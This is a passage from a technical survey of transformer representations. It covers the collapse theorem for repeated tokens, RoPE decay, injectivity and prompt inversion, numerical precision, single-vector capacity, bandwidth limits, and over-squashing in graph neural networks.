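### Prompts that end in different tokens

The theorem doesn't apply to two prompts that differ only in their last token, although Lee illustrates the collapse with such a pair. The confusion probably comes from the original paper's main text, where Barbero and colleagues say the key intuition is that the two sequences are "similar everywhere except at the last token" and call the repetition of the last token a technical consideration. They explain more precisely in the appendix that without the repetition, the residual connection would not necessarily let the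 representations converge.

In the uniform example with 1,000 ones, replacing the last 1 with a token whose value is 0 changes the attention output by only $1/1010$, or about 0.001. But the residual connection now adds 0 instead of 1, so the vectors after the attention step differ by 1.001. Adding another 1 to the original prompt changed the result by only 0.00001. Later layers could conceivably remove the larger difference, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

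The proof extends to prompts that have the same fixed ending after the repeated token, such as the strings of 1s in the paper's opening figure, which differ in length but all end in a single 0. Two such prompts have the same last token, so the residual terms cancel as before. The extra 1 and the few tokens of the ending each get a vanishing share of the attention at the last position. This matters in practice because a chat prompt usually continues after the string with a marker that opens the model's turn, and often with an instruction too.

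### Positional encodings that do not fade

Barbero and colleagues' Proposition B.4 shows why they need the condition on positional encodings. It takes two lists of scores, $(1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 1, \dots)$. At any even length, the total difference between their softmax weights is

$$\frac{2(e-1)}{e+1} \approx 0.92,$$

where the largest possible value is 2. The weights never converge, although every single weight tends to zero. Dispersion is therefore not enough to prove the theorem.

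A positional encoding could produce such lists if it gave a score of 1 to tokens at even distances and 0 to tokens at odd distances. One more token at the end would shift all distances by one and swap the two groups. Suppose a long text alternates between ones and zeros and ends in a zero, with values 1 and 0 as before. The ones are at odd distances from the last position and together receive about 27% of the weight. Repeating the final zero moves them to even distances, where they receive about 73%. The attention output jumps from 0.27 to 0.73, however long the text is. In a string of only ones, the swap would not change the output, because it would only redistribute weight among equal values.

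Rotary encoding (RoPE) has no component that alternates in exactly this way, but its influence need not fade with distance. The theorem's condition goes back to a claim by Su and colleagues, who invented RoPE, that the encoding weakens attention between distant tokens. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that this claim relies on unrealistic queries and keys, such as vectors whose entries are all equal.

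They make two mathematical arguments against the idea that RoPE makes attention scores shrink with distance. First, for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, a key can be rotated in advance so that RoPE aligns it with the query at exactly that distance, which is where it gets its highest score. Second, if the entries of queries and keys are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. The typical size of the scores doesn't depend on distance either, because a rotation leaves this distribution unchanged.

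*Round and Round We Go!* shares four of its five authors with the earlier paper that presented the collapse theorem. That paper's appendix acknowledges that RoPE may not always decay and leaves a precise treatment to future work, but maintains that the experiments support collapse in practice.

The theorem depends on how much a score changes when a distance grows by one. RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of entries and rotates each pair at its own speed. With the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000. If a pair contributes up to 10 points to a score, increasing the distance by one can change that contribution by at most about 0.001 points for the slowest pair, but by as much as 9.6 for the fastest. Heads that rely on slow pairs can therefore bring the two final vectors very close even though RoPE does not decay. In Gemma 7B, the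 slow pairs have much larger norms on average than the fast ones, which suggests that most heads work this way.

Some heads in Gemma 7B do rely on the fast pairs. One head in the first layer attends to the previous token, whatever it is. If a prompt ends in "cat dog", this head attends to "cat" from the last position, but if "dog" is repeated, it attends to "dog" instead. The final-token representations of the two prompts then stay distinct as long as the head remains sharp. *Round and Round We Go!* proves that RoPE allows such a head to be arbitrarily sharp up to any fixed length. If attention scores are bounded, dispersion eventually weakens the head as prompts get longer, but perhaps only beyond the lengths used in practice. The head can't help distinguish a long string of ones from the same string with an extra one, because it attends to a one in both cases.

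Barbero and colleagues tested several positional encodings in a single untrained attention layer with 64-dimensional vectors. They drew queries, keys and values at random and measured how far the last vector moved when they repeated the last token. The distance shrank as the sequence got longer, and it did so at similar lengths with sinusoidal encodings, with ALiBi (which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score) and with no encoding. To check Lemma B.2, they added small random amounts to the first 200 scores of a growing list. The difference between the weights with and without these additions declined as predicted.

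These tests provide little evidence about the disputed condition. When the values are independent random vectors with a mean of zero, any average spread over many of them is close to zero. The two attention outputs therefore become similar because both approach zero, even if their weights remain quite different. A prompt with a regular pattern, like the alternating digits above, would be a harder test.

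For a string of one repeated token, a later theorem makes the condition unnecessary. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, consider a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token. They prove that the last vector converges to the vector the model would compute for that token alone, without any context. After one attention step, the distance between the two is at most

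$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ is the largest difference between scores. The result holds for any bounded encoding that acts only on queries and keys, including RoPE. All copies have the same value in the first layer, so it doesn't matter how the encoding divides the attention among them. Only the prefix can make a difference, and its total weight shrinks. Since prompts with $n$ and $n+1$ copies approach the same limit, they also approach each other.

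Yona and colleagues looked for this convergence in the first attention layer of LLaMA-2. They compared the output for a single word such as "cat" with the output for the same word repeated up to 500 times after a short prefix. The two outputs moved visibly closer as the repetitions increased. The bound guarantees very little at such lengths. With a prefix of ten tokens, $r = 1$ and $\delta = 5.69$ (the average Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B), the bound falls below 0.01 only after about 590,000 copies.

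### When only the current token remains

A stronger result starts from random text instead of a particular pair of prompts. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, treat the token vectors as draws from a random process whose statistics stay the same throughout. An attention head then averages over more and more draws, and by the law of large numbers its output approaches a fixed value for each query. They show that the output at position $t$ tends to

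$$\gamma\, W_V\, \Sigma\, W_K^{\top} W_Q\, x_t,$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the query, key and value matrices and $\gamma$ is a positive number that depends on the query. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the token vectors, which records how their entries vary together. The earlier tokens affect the limit only through $\Sigma$.

For example, suppose each token is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and its score is half its value. Softmax then gives more weight to larger numbers, and the weighted average tends to $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ as the text gets longer. A second text with different numbers drawn from the same distribution would have the same limit.

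Xu and Fang extend this to a network with $L$ layers. As $t$ grows, the last vector approaches $F(x_t)$, where $F$ is a fixed function of the current token's input vector, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert x_t^{(L)} - F(x_t) \big\rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{t}$$

for some constant $C$. The mean squared error thus falls at the rate $1/t$. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 lowers the limit on it by a factor of 100, which corresponds to a factor of 10 in the typical distance. Two long texts from the same random process that end in the same token would then have almost the same final vector, even if they had no other passage in common. For Barbero and colleagues' theorem, the prompts have to be identical up to the repeated token.

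The function $F$ still depends on the statistics of the text. Xu and Fang use this to explain how a model can learn from examples in its prompt. Suppose each token contains two numbers, $u$ and $w = \beta u$. The covariance between $u$ and $w$ then depends on $\beta$, so a suitable head can use it to estimate the missing $w$ for a new $u$. Prompts with different $\beta$ lead to different outputs at any length, although the individual examples no longer matter.

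They also apply the theorem to text a model generates itself. If the final vector depends only on the current token, each new token depends only on the one before it, and the output can settle into a loop. On this account, repetition in long outputs comes from attention itself, not from the method of choosing tokens.

These conclusions require strong assumptions about the vectors entering every layer. Their statistics must not change along the text, and the dependence between tokens must fade fast enough with distance. The vectors must also follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. Word embeddings can't do so exactly, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points and an elliptical distribution spreads continuously in all directions. The elliptical assumption gives the limit its simple formula, but a single head's output converges to a fixed value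 for each query even without it.

The theorem also restricts attention in two ways. The scores contain no positional encoding, so the proof doesn't cover heads that select a token by its distance. The size of the queries is also limited, which means the scores of any one query have a standard deviation of at most 1. If the scores were normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 4,000 would be about 7 points apart. Veličković and colleagues found a smaller spread than that in the average head of Gemma 2B, but the widest spreads they measured were far larger.

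In one experiment, Xu and Fang fed normally distributed vectors with 32 to 256 entries into a single attention head with random weights. The direction of its output came closer to the predicted one as the context grew. In another, they set the weights of one head and of an eight-layer stack by hand to solve linear regression problems from examples. The outputs closely matched the theory after a few hundred examples. Neither experiment used a trained language model, so neither tested whether a trained network forgets its context or whether this forgetting causes repetition.

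Real prompts often break the assumptions. A question at the end of a long document has different statistics from the document, and Xu and Fang mention changes between the turns of a conversation. An instruction in the first line can determine the right answer thousands of tokens later, so dependence doesn't always fade with distance. A code number that occurs once has almost no effect on the covariance of a long text, yet trained models can find it. BlockSearch, for example, nearly always found the right document among 500, which would be impossible if its final vector depended only on the last token and the overall statistics of the prompt.

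## Whether the final vector still identifies the prompt

The collapse theorem shows that the final vectors of certain prompts get closer as the prompts get longer. It doesn't show that they become equal, and a proof from 2025 implies that in exact arithmetic they almost never do. For a model to tell two prompts apart, the difference between their final vectors also has to be large enough to survive rounding, and the output layer has to turn it into a different choice of token.

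### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability 1, a decoder-only transformer gives different final vectors for any two different prompts. This holds when training starts from random parameters with a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. The theorem applies to a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite.

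The proof relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Such a function can't be zero over an interval unless it is zero everywhere. Sine, for example, is zero only at isolated points. ReLU, an older activation function for MLPs, isn't real-analytic, because it is zero for every negative input but not for positive ones. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, and all of them use real-analytic activation functions.

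For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let

$$h(\theta) = \big\lVert y(s;\theta) - y(s';\theta) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ is the final vector and $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. Every step of the transformer is real-analytic, so $h$ is too. It is therefore either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set without volume, much as a line drawn on paper has no area. A single choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to show that $h$ isn't zero everywhere.

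For every pair of prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give the two prompts different final vectors. They switch off the layers if the prompts differ in their last token or length, so that the final vector depends only on the last token's embedding and position. Otherwise, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Random parameters then have zero probability of giving both prompts the same final vector. Since there are finitely many pairs, the probability that this happens for any of them is also zero. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent doesn't map a region of parameter space with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

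For prompts of different lengths, this construction needs position vectors like those of GPT-2. If rotary encoding is the only positional signal, one kind of pair collides whatever the parameters are. Suppose one prompt is a single token $a$, the other is $a$ twice, and no start token precedes them. All positions have the same value vector, so every weighted average of these vectors is also the same, and the two final vectors are exactly equal. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves a refined version of the theorem that allows for this case. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all parameters, or almost all parameters separate every pair. Many models put a special start token before the text. This removes the exception because the start token's share of the attention depends on how many copies of $a$ follow it.

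### How both theorems can be true

In the uniform-attention example from the discussion of the collapse theorem, a prompt with ten other tokens and $n$ ones gives the output $n/(10+n)$. The map from $n$ to the output is injective, but the outputs for $n$ and $n+1$ ones get arbitrarily close as $n$ grows.

A full transformer can also map different prompts to distinct final vectors that are very close together. For any maximum prompt length, injectivity means that the smallest distance between the final vectors of two different prompts is greater than zero. The injectivity theorem sets no lower limit above zero on that distance, which can shrink as the maximum length increases. Under the conditions of the collapse theorem, it shrinks towards zero.

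Some shrinking of the distances between final vectors is inevitable in any network that keeps those vectors within a bounded region. There are infinitely many possible prompts, and a bounded region in a finite-dimensional space cannot hold infinitely many points that are all at least a fixed distance apart. Barbero and colleagues go further by identifying particular prompts whose final vectors crowd together, and people might use these prompts in a counting task.

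Nikolaou and colleagues describe transformers as lossless, which is true of an idealised network whose parameters are real numbers. They name quantisation, the rounding of numbers to a coarser grid, as one way to create collisions. Von Strauss excludes low-precision training and the clipping of weights or gradients from his proof. On a computer, every parameter already lies on a finite grid. A single grid point has no volume but can have positive probability, so showing that collisions occur only on a set without volume no longer rules them out.

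### Rounding to 16 bits

Language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. The spacing between adjacent bf16 numbers grows with their magnitude. It is 1/256 (about 0.0039) between 0.5 and 1, 1/128 between 1 and 2, and 1 between 128 and 256.

In the uniform-attention example, going from 40 ones to 41 raises the output by 0.00392, just over the spacing. Each further 1 raises it by less than the spacing, but two neighbouring outputs can still round to different numbers if they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The outputs for 44 and 45 ones are the first that round to the same number. All outputs for 722 to 1,013 ones round to 0.98828, and with more than 5,110 ones the output rounds to exactly 1.

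This example illustrates rounding and does not model a real network. Even here, the threshold depends on how the number encodes the count. If each 1 has the value 0 and every other token has the value 1, the output is $10/(10+n)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Since bf16 spaces small numbers more finely, the change from adding another 1 first falls below the spacing at 133 ones instead of 41. A real final vector has thousands of entries, and two vectors are identical only if every pair of corresponding entries rounds to the same number.

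Barbero and colleagues measured the distances in a real network, Gemma 7B. Their prompt was "How many ones are in the following sequences?", followed by a string of digits. One version compared a string of ones with the same string plus another 1. Another used random digits ending in either one 1 or two 1s. They defined the distance as the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two vectors at the last layer.

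The distance was near machine precision for strings of about 50 ones. It fell more slowly for random digits, but kept falling as the strings got longer. The uniform-attention example likewise converges fastest for strings of a single repeated token. The representations also collapsed when the prompt asked the model to copy a string of ones, but commas between the digits kept them apart.

Two vectors can differ even when the distance between them is near machine precision. A difference of 0.002 is half the bf16 spacing for an entry near 0.7, but about four times the spacing for an entry near 0.1. Barbero and colleagues report their distances as an average over heads, with the minimum and maximum, but the final vector isn't divided into heads, so it is unclear whether they measured the exact vector that the output layer uses. A tokeniser may also merge several 1s into a single token, though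 Barbero and colleagues say they took this into account and tried to limit its effects.

### Collision tests with ordinary texts

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six families of models: GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and TinyStories. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, the text collections C4 and The Pile, and Python code on GitHub, and compared all 5 billion pairs. No two final vectors came near their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. At the last layer, the closest pair was 0.620 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.274 apart in Mistral-7B.

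Random samples of ordinary text contain few pairs that differ only by one more copy of the last token, but the closest pairs found resemble this case. In Llama and Mistral, they were nearly identical pieces of Python code, one of which typically had one or more extra line breaks at the end. In the printed examples, however, the shorter piece seems to end in something other than a line break, so the last tokens differ and the collapse theorem doesn't apply.

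In a larger test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest final vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among 343 billion pairs. That total is ten times the 34 billion pairs that Gemma's vocabulary allows, so they evidently compared only prompts with the same beginning and different last tokens. The residual connection makes such prompts relatively easy to separate. A harder test would have compared long strings of one repeated token with the same strings plus one more copy of that token.

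The effect of prompt length also remains unclear, despite the many comparisons. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, the smallest distance rose quickly over the first tokens and then levelled off. Nikolaou and colleagues take this as a sign that collisions are unlikely at any length. But GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and a trend among ordinary texts within that limit doesn't show what happens with repeated tokens or much longer prompts.

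The bf16 results come from von Strauss, who tested Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on film reviews and web texts of 16 to 512 tokens. No two prompts had bit-for-bit identical vectors at any layer. The raw distances between vectors grew with depth, mostly because the vectors got longer. After von Strauss divided by the vectors' average length, the distances were roughly stable across layers, and at the last layer they were also fairly stable across prompt lengths. The rising distances that Nikolaou and colleagues found in deeper layers may therefore reflect longer vectors more than better separation.

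Von Strauss also finds that the final vector moves less per changed token in longer prompts. This seems to support collapse, but at least part of the effect comes from how it is measured. The measure divides the distance between two final vectors by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. Unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so going from 16 tokens to 512 makes the divisor about 32 times larger, even if the vectors stay equally far apart. The comparison also requires prompts of equal length, so it leaves out all the pairs in the collapse theorem.

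### Quantisation

Developers often quantise a finished model to make it faster. Barbero and colleagues predict that this causes collapse at shorter prompt lengths, because coarser numbers make two converging vectors indistinguishable sooner. The prediction concerns the precision of the activations, the vectors that the network computes. Many quantised models have coarse weights but compute their activations with more bits.

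Nikolaou and colleagues tested models with quantised weights and found no collisions. The table shows the smallest distances they measured at the last layer for 32-bit weights and two coarser formats, 8-bit INT8 and 4-bit FP4.

| Model | 32-bit weights | INT8 weights | FP4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

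They conclude that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance. That is true for INT8, but FP4 increased it 1.8-fold for Llama and 1.5-fold for Mistral. The baseline is uncertain too, since the distance for unquantised Llama is 1.274 here and 0.620 in the main test. Larger distances also don't prove better separation, because a quantised model may produce longer vectors.

Von Strauss stored the last-position vectors from every layer and then rounded their entries to 8 or 4 bits. No two vectors became identical at 8 bits, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs became identical in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

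The difference follows from the size of the rounding step $\delta$. Rounding moves each of the $d$ entries by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves a whole vector by at most $\delta\sqrt{d}/2$. Two vectors whose distance is at least $m$ therefore remain distinct if

$$\delta \sqrt{d} < m.$$

With $b$ bits, the step in this experiment is $2R/(2^b - 1)$, where $R$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in that layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. The condition then holds at 8 bits if $R$ is less than about $2m$, but at 4 bits only if $R$ is less than about $m/8$. According to von Strauss, the deeper layers violate the 4-bit condition, and the collisions occur there.

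One extreme entry makes the rounding step coarse for all the others, so a scheme with a separate scale for each entry would probably cause fewer collisions. But von Strauss rounded the vectors only after the model had computed them. In a model that runs with 4-bit activations, rounding errors could also build up from layer to layer. Neither experiment measured how precision affects the length at which strings of one repeated token collapse, so Barbero and colleagues' prediction remains largely untested.

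### From a different vector to a different answer

Two final vectors can differ and still lead to the same token. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for tokens $a$ and $b$. The lead of $a$ over $b$ before the last softmax is $(w_a - w_b)\cdot y$. If the final vector changes by $\Delta$, the lead changes by at most

$$\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert \, \lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

Suppose that $w_a - w_b$ has length 2 and that the final vectors of two prompts are 0.01 apart. Then $a$'s lead over $b$ can differ by at most 0.02 between the prompts. If $a$ leads by 0.5 for the first prompt, it leads by at least 0.48 for the second. If the right token is $a$ for the first prompt and $b$ for the second, a model that always picks the most likely token gets the second wrong, even without rounding.

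In exact arithmetic, the probabilities for the two prompts would still differ slightly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the injectivity proof extends from final vectors to output distributions, and relies on Nikolaou and colleagues for how to treat finite precision. It also cites work in which researchers often recovered a prompt from the model's output distribution. But an ordinary user receives only the chosen token, not the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

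Two final vectors can be far apart and still give the same answer. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next token was always "dog", but even the two closest final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.2 apart. So a vector can retain plenty of information about the earlier text that doesn't affect the next word. For a task such as counting, the total distance between two vectors matters less than the distance along the directions that separate one answer from the other.

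### Recovering the prompt with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues also present SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at every position of a layer inside the model. At the first position, SIPIT tries tokens until the model produces the observed vector. It keeps the matching token and repeats the search at each later position, where only one token is unknown because the earlier ones have been recovered. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this takes at most $T \times V$ trials. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

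In a test with GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including ten random token sequences. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from Llama-3.1-8B with FP4 weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. In theory, SIPIT tolerates vector errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

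The final vector alone can't be used to confirm the prompt one token at a time, so an exhaustive search for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt would have to cover about $10^{94}$ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final vector is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accepts their theorem and treats computing the inverse efficiently as the remaining difficulty. Its method, like theirs, starts from the vectors at all positions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

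SIPIT therefore provides little evidence against collapse. If a prompt contains 1,000 ones, the number of stored vectors gives its length. At each position, SIPIT only has to distinguish a 1 from other tokens after the same prefix, so it never needs to tell a string of 1,000 ones from a string of 1,001 by their final vectors.

### How much one vector can hold

A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 requires $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits if all tokens are equally likely, so the vector can encode at most 3,945 arbitrary tokens. There are more prompts of 3,946 tokens than possible vectors, so at least two of them must have exactly the same final vector. No architecture or training method can avoid such collisions at a fixed size and precision.

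A vector needs only about 10 bits to record the number of ones in a string of up to 1,000, so collapse in such short strings must come from the way attention computes the vector, not from a lack of capacity. The capacity limit is less severe for ordinary text than for a random sequence, because ordinary text is much more predictable. At 3 bits per token, for example, 65,536 bits would be enough for nearly 22,000 tokens.

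Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a model can get out of a single vector. They kept the model's parameters fixed, placed one trainable vector before the text, and adjusted that vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, one vector was enough for the model to predict 1,568 tokens from a book with over 99% accuracy. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. They measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding tokens at every step.

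A language model can predict many words of a book without the vector. On average, the vector added 1,094 correct tokens to those the model predicted on its own. It reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 bits for random words, or roughly 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits. The similar figures suggest that the limit depends on how unpredictable a text is, not on how many tokens it has. The limit also varies between models. It was 80 tokens for Pythia-160M and only 128 for Pythia-2.8B, fewer than for some models half its size.

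These results show that a model can use thousands of bits from one vector, but not that it can write that much into its final vector. Kuratov and colleagues optimised an input vector separately for each text, with the whole text available as the target. The model could then attend to this vector again for every new token, whereas the output layer uses a final vector for a single prediction. They report that when a trained encoder computes the compressed vectors instead, lossless compression typically reaches no more than about ten tokens per vector. The gap suggests that the difficulty is getting the right information into the vector.

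### How much can pass between positions

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, study this difficulty with a simplified model of communication inside a transformer. They split the prompt at an arbitrary point into an earlier and a later part. The earlier part can send a message of $a$ bits, computed without access to the later part, as the causal mask requires. The later part must then give the answer using its own tokens, this message, and at most $b$ individual tokens that it looks up in the earlier part. They call this model a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO.

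A method solves a problem only if it works for every split, including the one just before the last token, where everything else in the prompt has to reach the last position through attention. If the later part looks up more than $b$ tokens, it receives an arbitrary $b$ of them, and the method must still work. A problem is easy in this model if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for prompts of any length $n$.

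| Problem | Bits in the message | Tokens looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Find the token at a given position | 0 | 1 |
| Decide whether two strings are equal | 1 | 1 |
| Decide whether the number of ones is odd | 1 | 0 |
| Decide whether there are more ones than zeros | about $\log_2 n$ | 0 |

The last problem is hard in this sense because the message has to grow with the prompt. If a string of 16 digits is split in the middle, the first half has nine possible counts of ones, from 0 to 8. A 3-bit message can take only eight values, so two counts, say 4 and 5, must produce the same message. If the second half contains 4 ones, the total is 8 in one case and 9 in the other, and only 9 is a majority. The later part can't distinguish these cases without looking up tokens. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the message still needs order $\log n$ bits even if the later part can look up $n^{0.99}$ tokens.

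Other problems require much more. One is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, given a list of its links. This includes deciding whether a conclusion follows from a chain of implications. The best method Schnabel and colleagues know for this problem is to pass on the entire earlier part of the input.

Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that the effective bandwidth of language models, the amount of information that passes accurately between positions, is a small constant. This is a far stronger claim than the capacity limit. A majority problem with a million digits needs a message of only about 20 bits, while Kuratov and colleagues recovered thousands of bits from one vector. The conjecture rests mainly on model behaviour. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on the easy problems at every size tested but failed on even fairly small instances of the hard ones.

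Such failures may also come from limits on computation or positional information. The simplified model assumes perfect information about positions and unlimited computation on both sides of the split, and real transformers have neither. For example, deciding whether the number of ones is odd requires communicating only one bit across the split, but Barbero and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that found the problem difficult for transformers.

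The bandwidth limit applies to a single answer token. If a model can write intermediate steps, 2 bits and 3 looked-up tokens are enough for any problem that a computer can solve, although the number of steps may be impractically large. In the experiments by Schnabel and colleagues, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed very well on the hard problems but used a very large number of tokens.

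## Over-squashing in graph neural networks

The term over-squashing comes from research on graph neural networks. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each node has to gather information from other nodes into one fixed-size vector, as the last position of a transformer does with information from earlier positions. The sensitivity bound of Barbero and colleagues for transformers follows the graph version derived below.

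### Message passing

Every node starts with a vector that describes it, for example by encoding an atom's type. In each layer, a node receives a message from every neighbour, sums or averages the messages, and uses the result to update its vector. This procedure is called message passing. All nodes update at once, so information travels one edge per layer. After $r$ layers, a node's vector can depend on all nodes within $r$ steps, which form its receptive field.

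A graph's shape determines how fast a node's receptive field grows. On a long chain, each layer adds two nodes. In a binary tree where every node has two children, the root gains 2 nodes in the first layer, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth, while its vector stays the same size. In *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, Alon and Yahav (2020) named the resulting loss of information over-squashing and compared it to the bottleneck in recurrent networks, where the receptive field grows only linearly.

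### The tree-matching experiment

Alon and Yahav tested the idea on binary trees in which all messages flow towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of extra neighbours. The root also has extra neighbours, and the network must predict the letter of the leaf that has the same number of them. The pairing of letters and numbers changes between examples. Because the nodes below the root receive no information about its neighbours, they have to pass on all the pairs.

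At depth 3, where the tree has 8 leaves, all four types of network tested learned the training examples perfectly. At depth 4, a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines messages with fixed weights, reached only 70% accuracy. A graph attention network (GAT) still reached 100%, probably because the root could ignore the half of the tree without the right leaf. At depth 5, no network fitted the data perfectly. These accuracies are for training examples that the networks had seen tens of thousands of times, so poor generalisation can't explain the failures.

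Alon and Yahav also calculated how large the vectors must be to distinguish all arrangements of the letters. By this calculation, depth 4 requires about 29 bits and depth 5 about 87. The networks' vectors had 32 numbers of 32 bits each, or 1,024 bits, which is too few only from depth 8 onward. The networks therefore failed at depths where their vectors had many more bits than required. Alon and Yahav point out that training may not find a way to store the information even if one exists. Larger vectors helped, but even networks with 512 numbers per vector fitted trees of depth 7 at most.

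They then took networks that other researchers had tuned for practical tasks, linked every node to every other in the last layer only, and retrained them. On QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules with 13 chemical properties to predict, this reduced the error by 42% on average across six types of network. Doubling the vector size reduced it by only 5.5%. The original networks already had enough layers to span at least 90% of the molecules, and extra layers didn't help, so the gain didn't come from letting information travel farther. The error rose by 1,500% when every layer linked all nodes, which made the network ignore the chemical bonds.

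The fully connected last layer brought smaller gains on other tasks, reducing error by 12% in classifying enzymes and by 4.8% in predicting whether compounds act against lung cancer. These results show that direct links help, but not why. Less information may have to share a vector, or each signal may weaken less because it passes through fewer layers.

### A bound on sensitivity

The loss of strength is easier to analyse mathematically. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proposed to measure over-squashing by the derivative of one node's final vector with respect to another node's input. For simplicity, let each node hold a single number. One layer is then

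$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(h_i^{(\ell)},\ \sum_j \hat A_{ij}\,\psi\big(h_i^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\ell)}\big)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ computes the messages and $\phi$ the update. If $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same node, $\hat A_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{c_i c_j}$, where $c_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$ plus one. Otherwise $\hat A_{ij}$ is zero.

Take a node $s$ that is exactly $r$ steps from node $i$, and a network with $r$ layers. One layer before the end, $i$ can't yet depend on the input $x_s$, because information from $s$ has travelled only $r-1$ steps. It can therefore reach $i$ only through the neighbours' messages. If the derivatives of $\phi$ and $\psi$ never exceed $C_\phi$ and $C_\psi$ in size, the chain rule gives

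$$\left|\frac{\partial h_i^{(r)}}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C_\phi C_\psi \sum_j \hat A_{ij} \left|\frac{\partial h_j^{(r-1)}}{\partial x_s}\right|.$$

The same step applies to each neighbour that is $r-1$ steps from $s$, and neighbours further away contribute nothing. After $r$ repetitions, only the derivative of $x_s$ with respect to itself remains, which is 1. Hence

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_i^{(r)}}{\partial x_s}\right| \le (C_\phi C_\psi)^r\,(\hat A^r)_{is}.$$

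The entry $(\hat A^r)_{is}$ is a sum over all routes of $r$ steps from $s$ to $i$, where each route contributes the product of the weights $\hat A$ along it.

Consider two triangles, $a, b, c$ and $d, e, f$, joined by a single bridge between $c$ and $d$. Counting the node itself, $c_a$ and $c_e$ are 3, while $c_c$ and $c_d$ are 4. The only three-step route from $a$ to $e$ crosses the bridge, so

$$(\hat A^3)_{ea} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3 \cdot 4}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{4 \cdot 4}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{4 \cdot 3}} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.021.$$

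The table compares this with other graphs, taking $C_\phi C_\psi = 1$. In the groups, all nodes are linked to one another.

| Graph | Steps between the two nodes | Limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four nodes in a row | 3 | 0.056 |
| Two groups of 3, one bridge | 3 | 0.021 |
| Two groups of 10, one bridge | 3 | 0.00083 |
| Two groups of 10, each node linked to a partner in the other group | 2 | 0.017 |

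Distance alone therefore doesn't determine the limit. In the larger groups, each node divides its attention among more neighbours, and only one edge carries information between groups.

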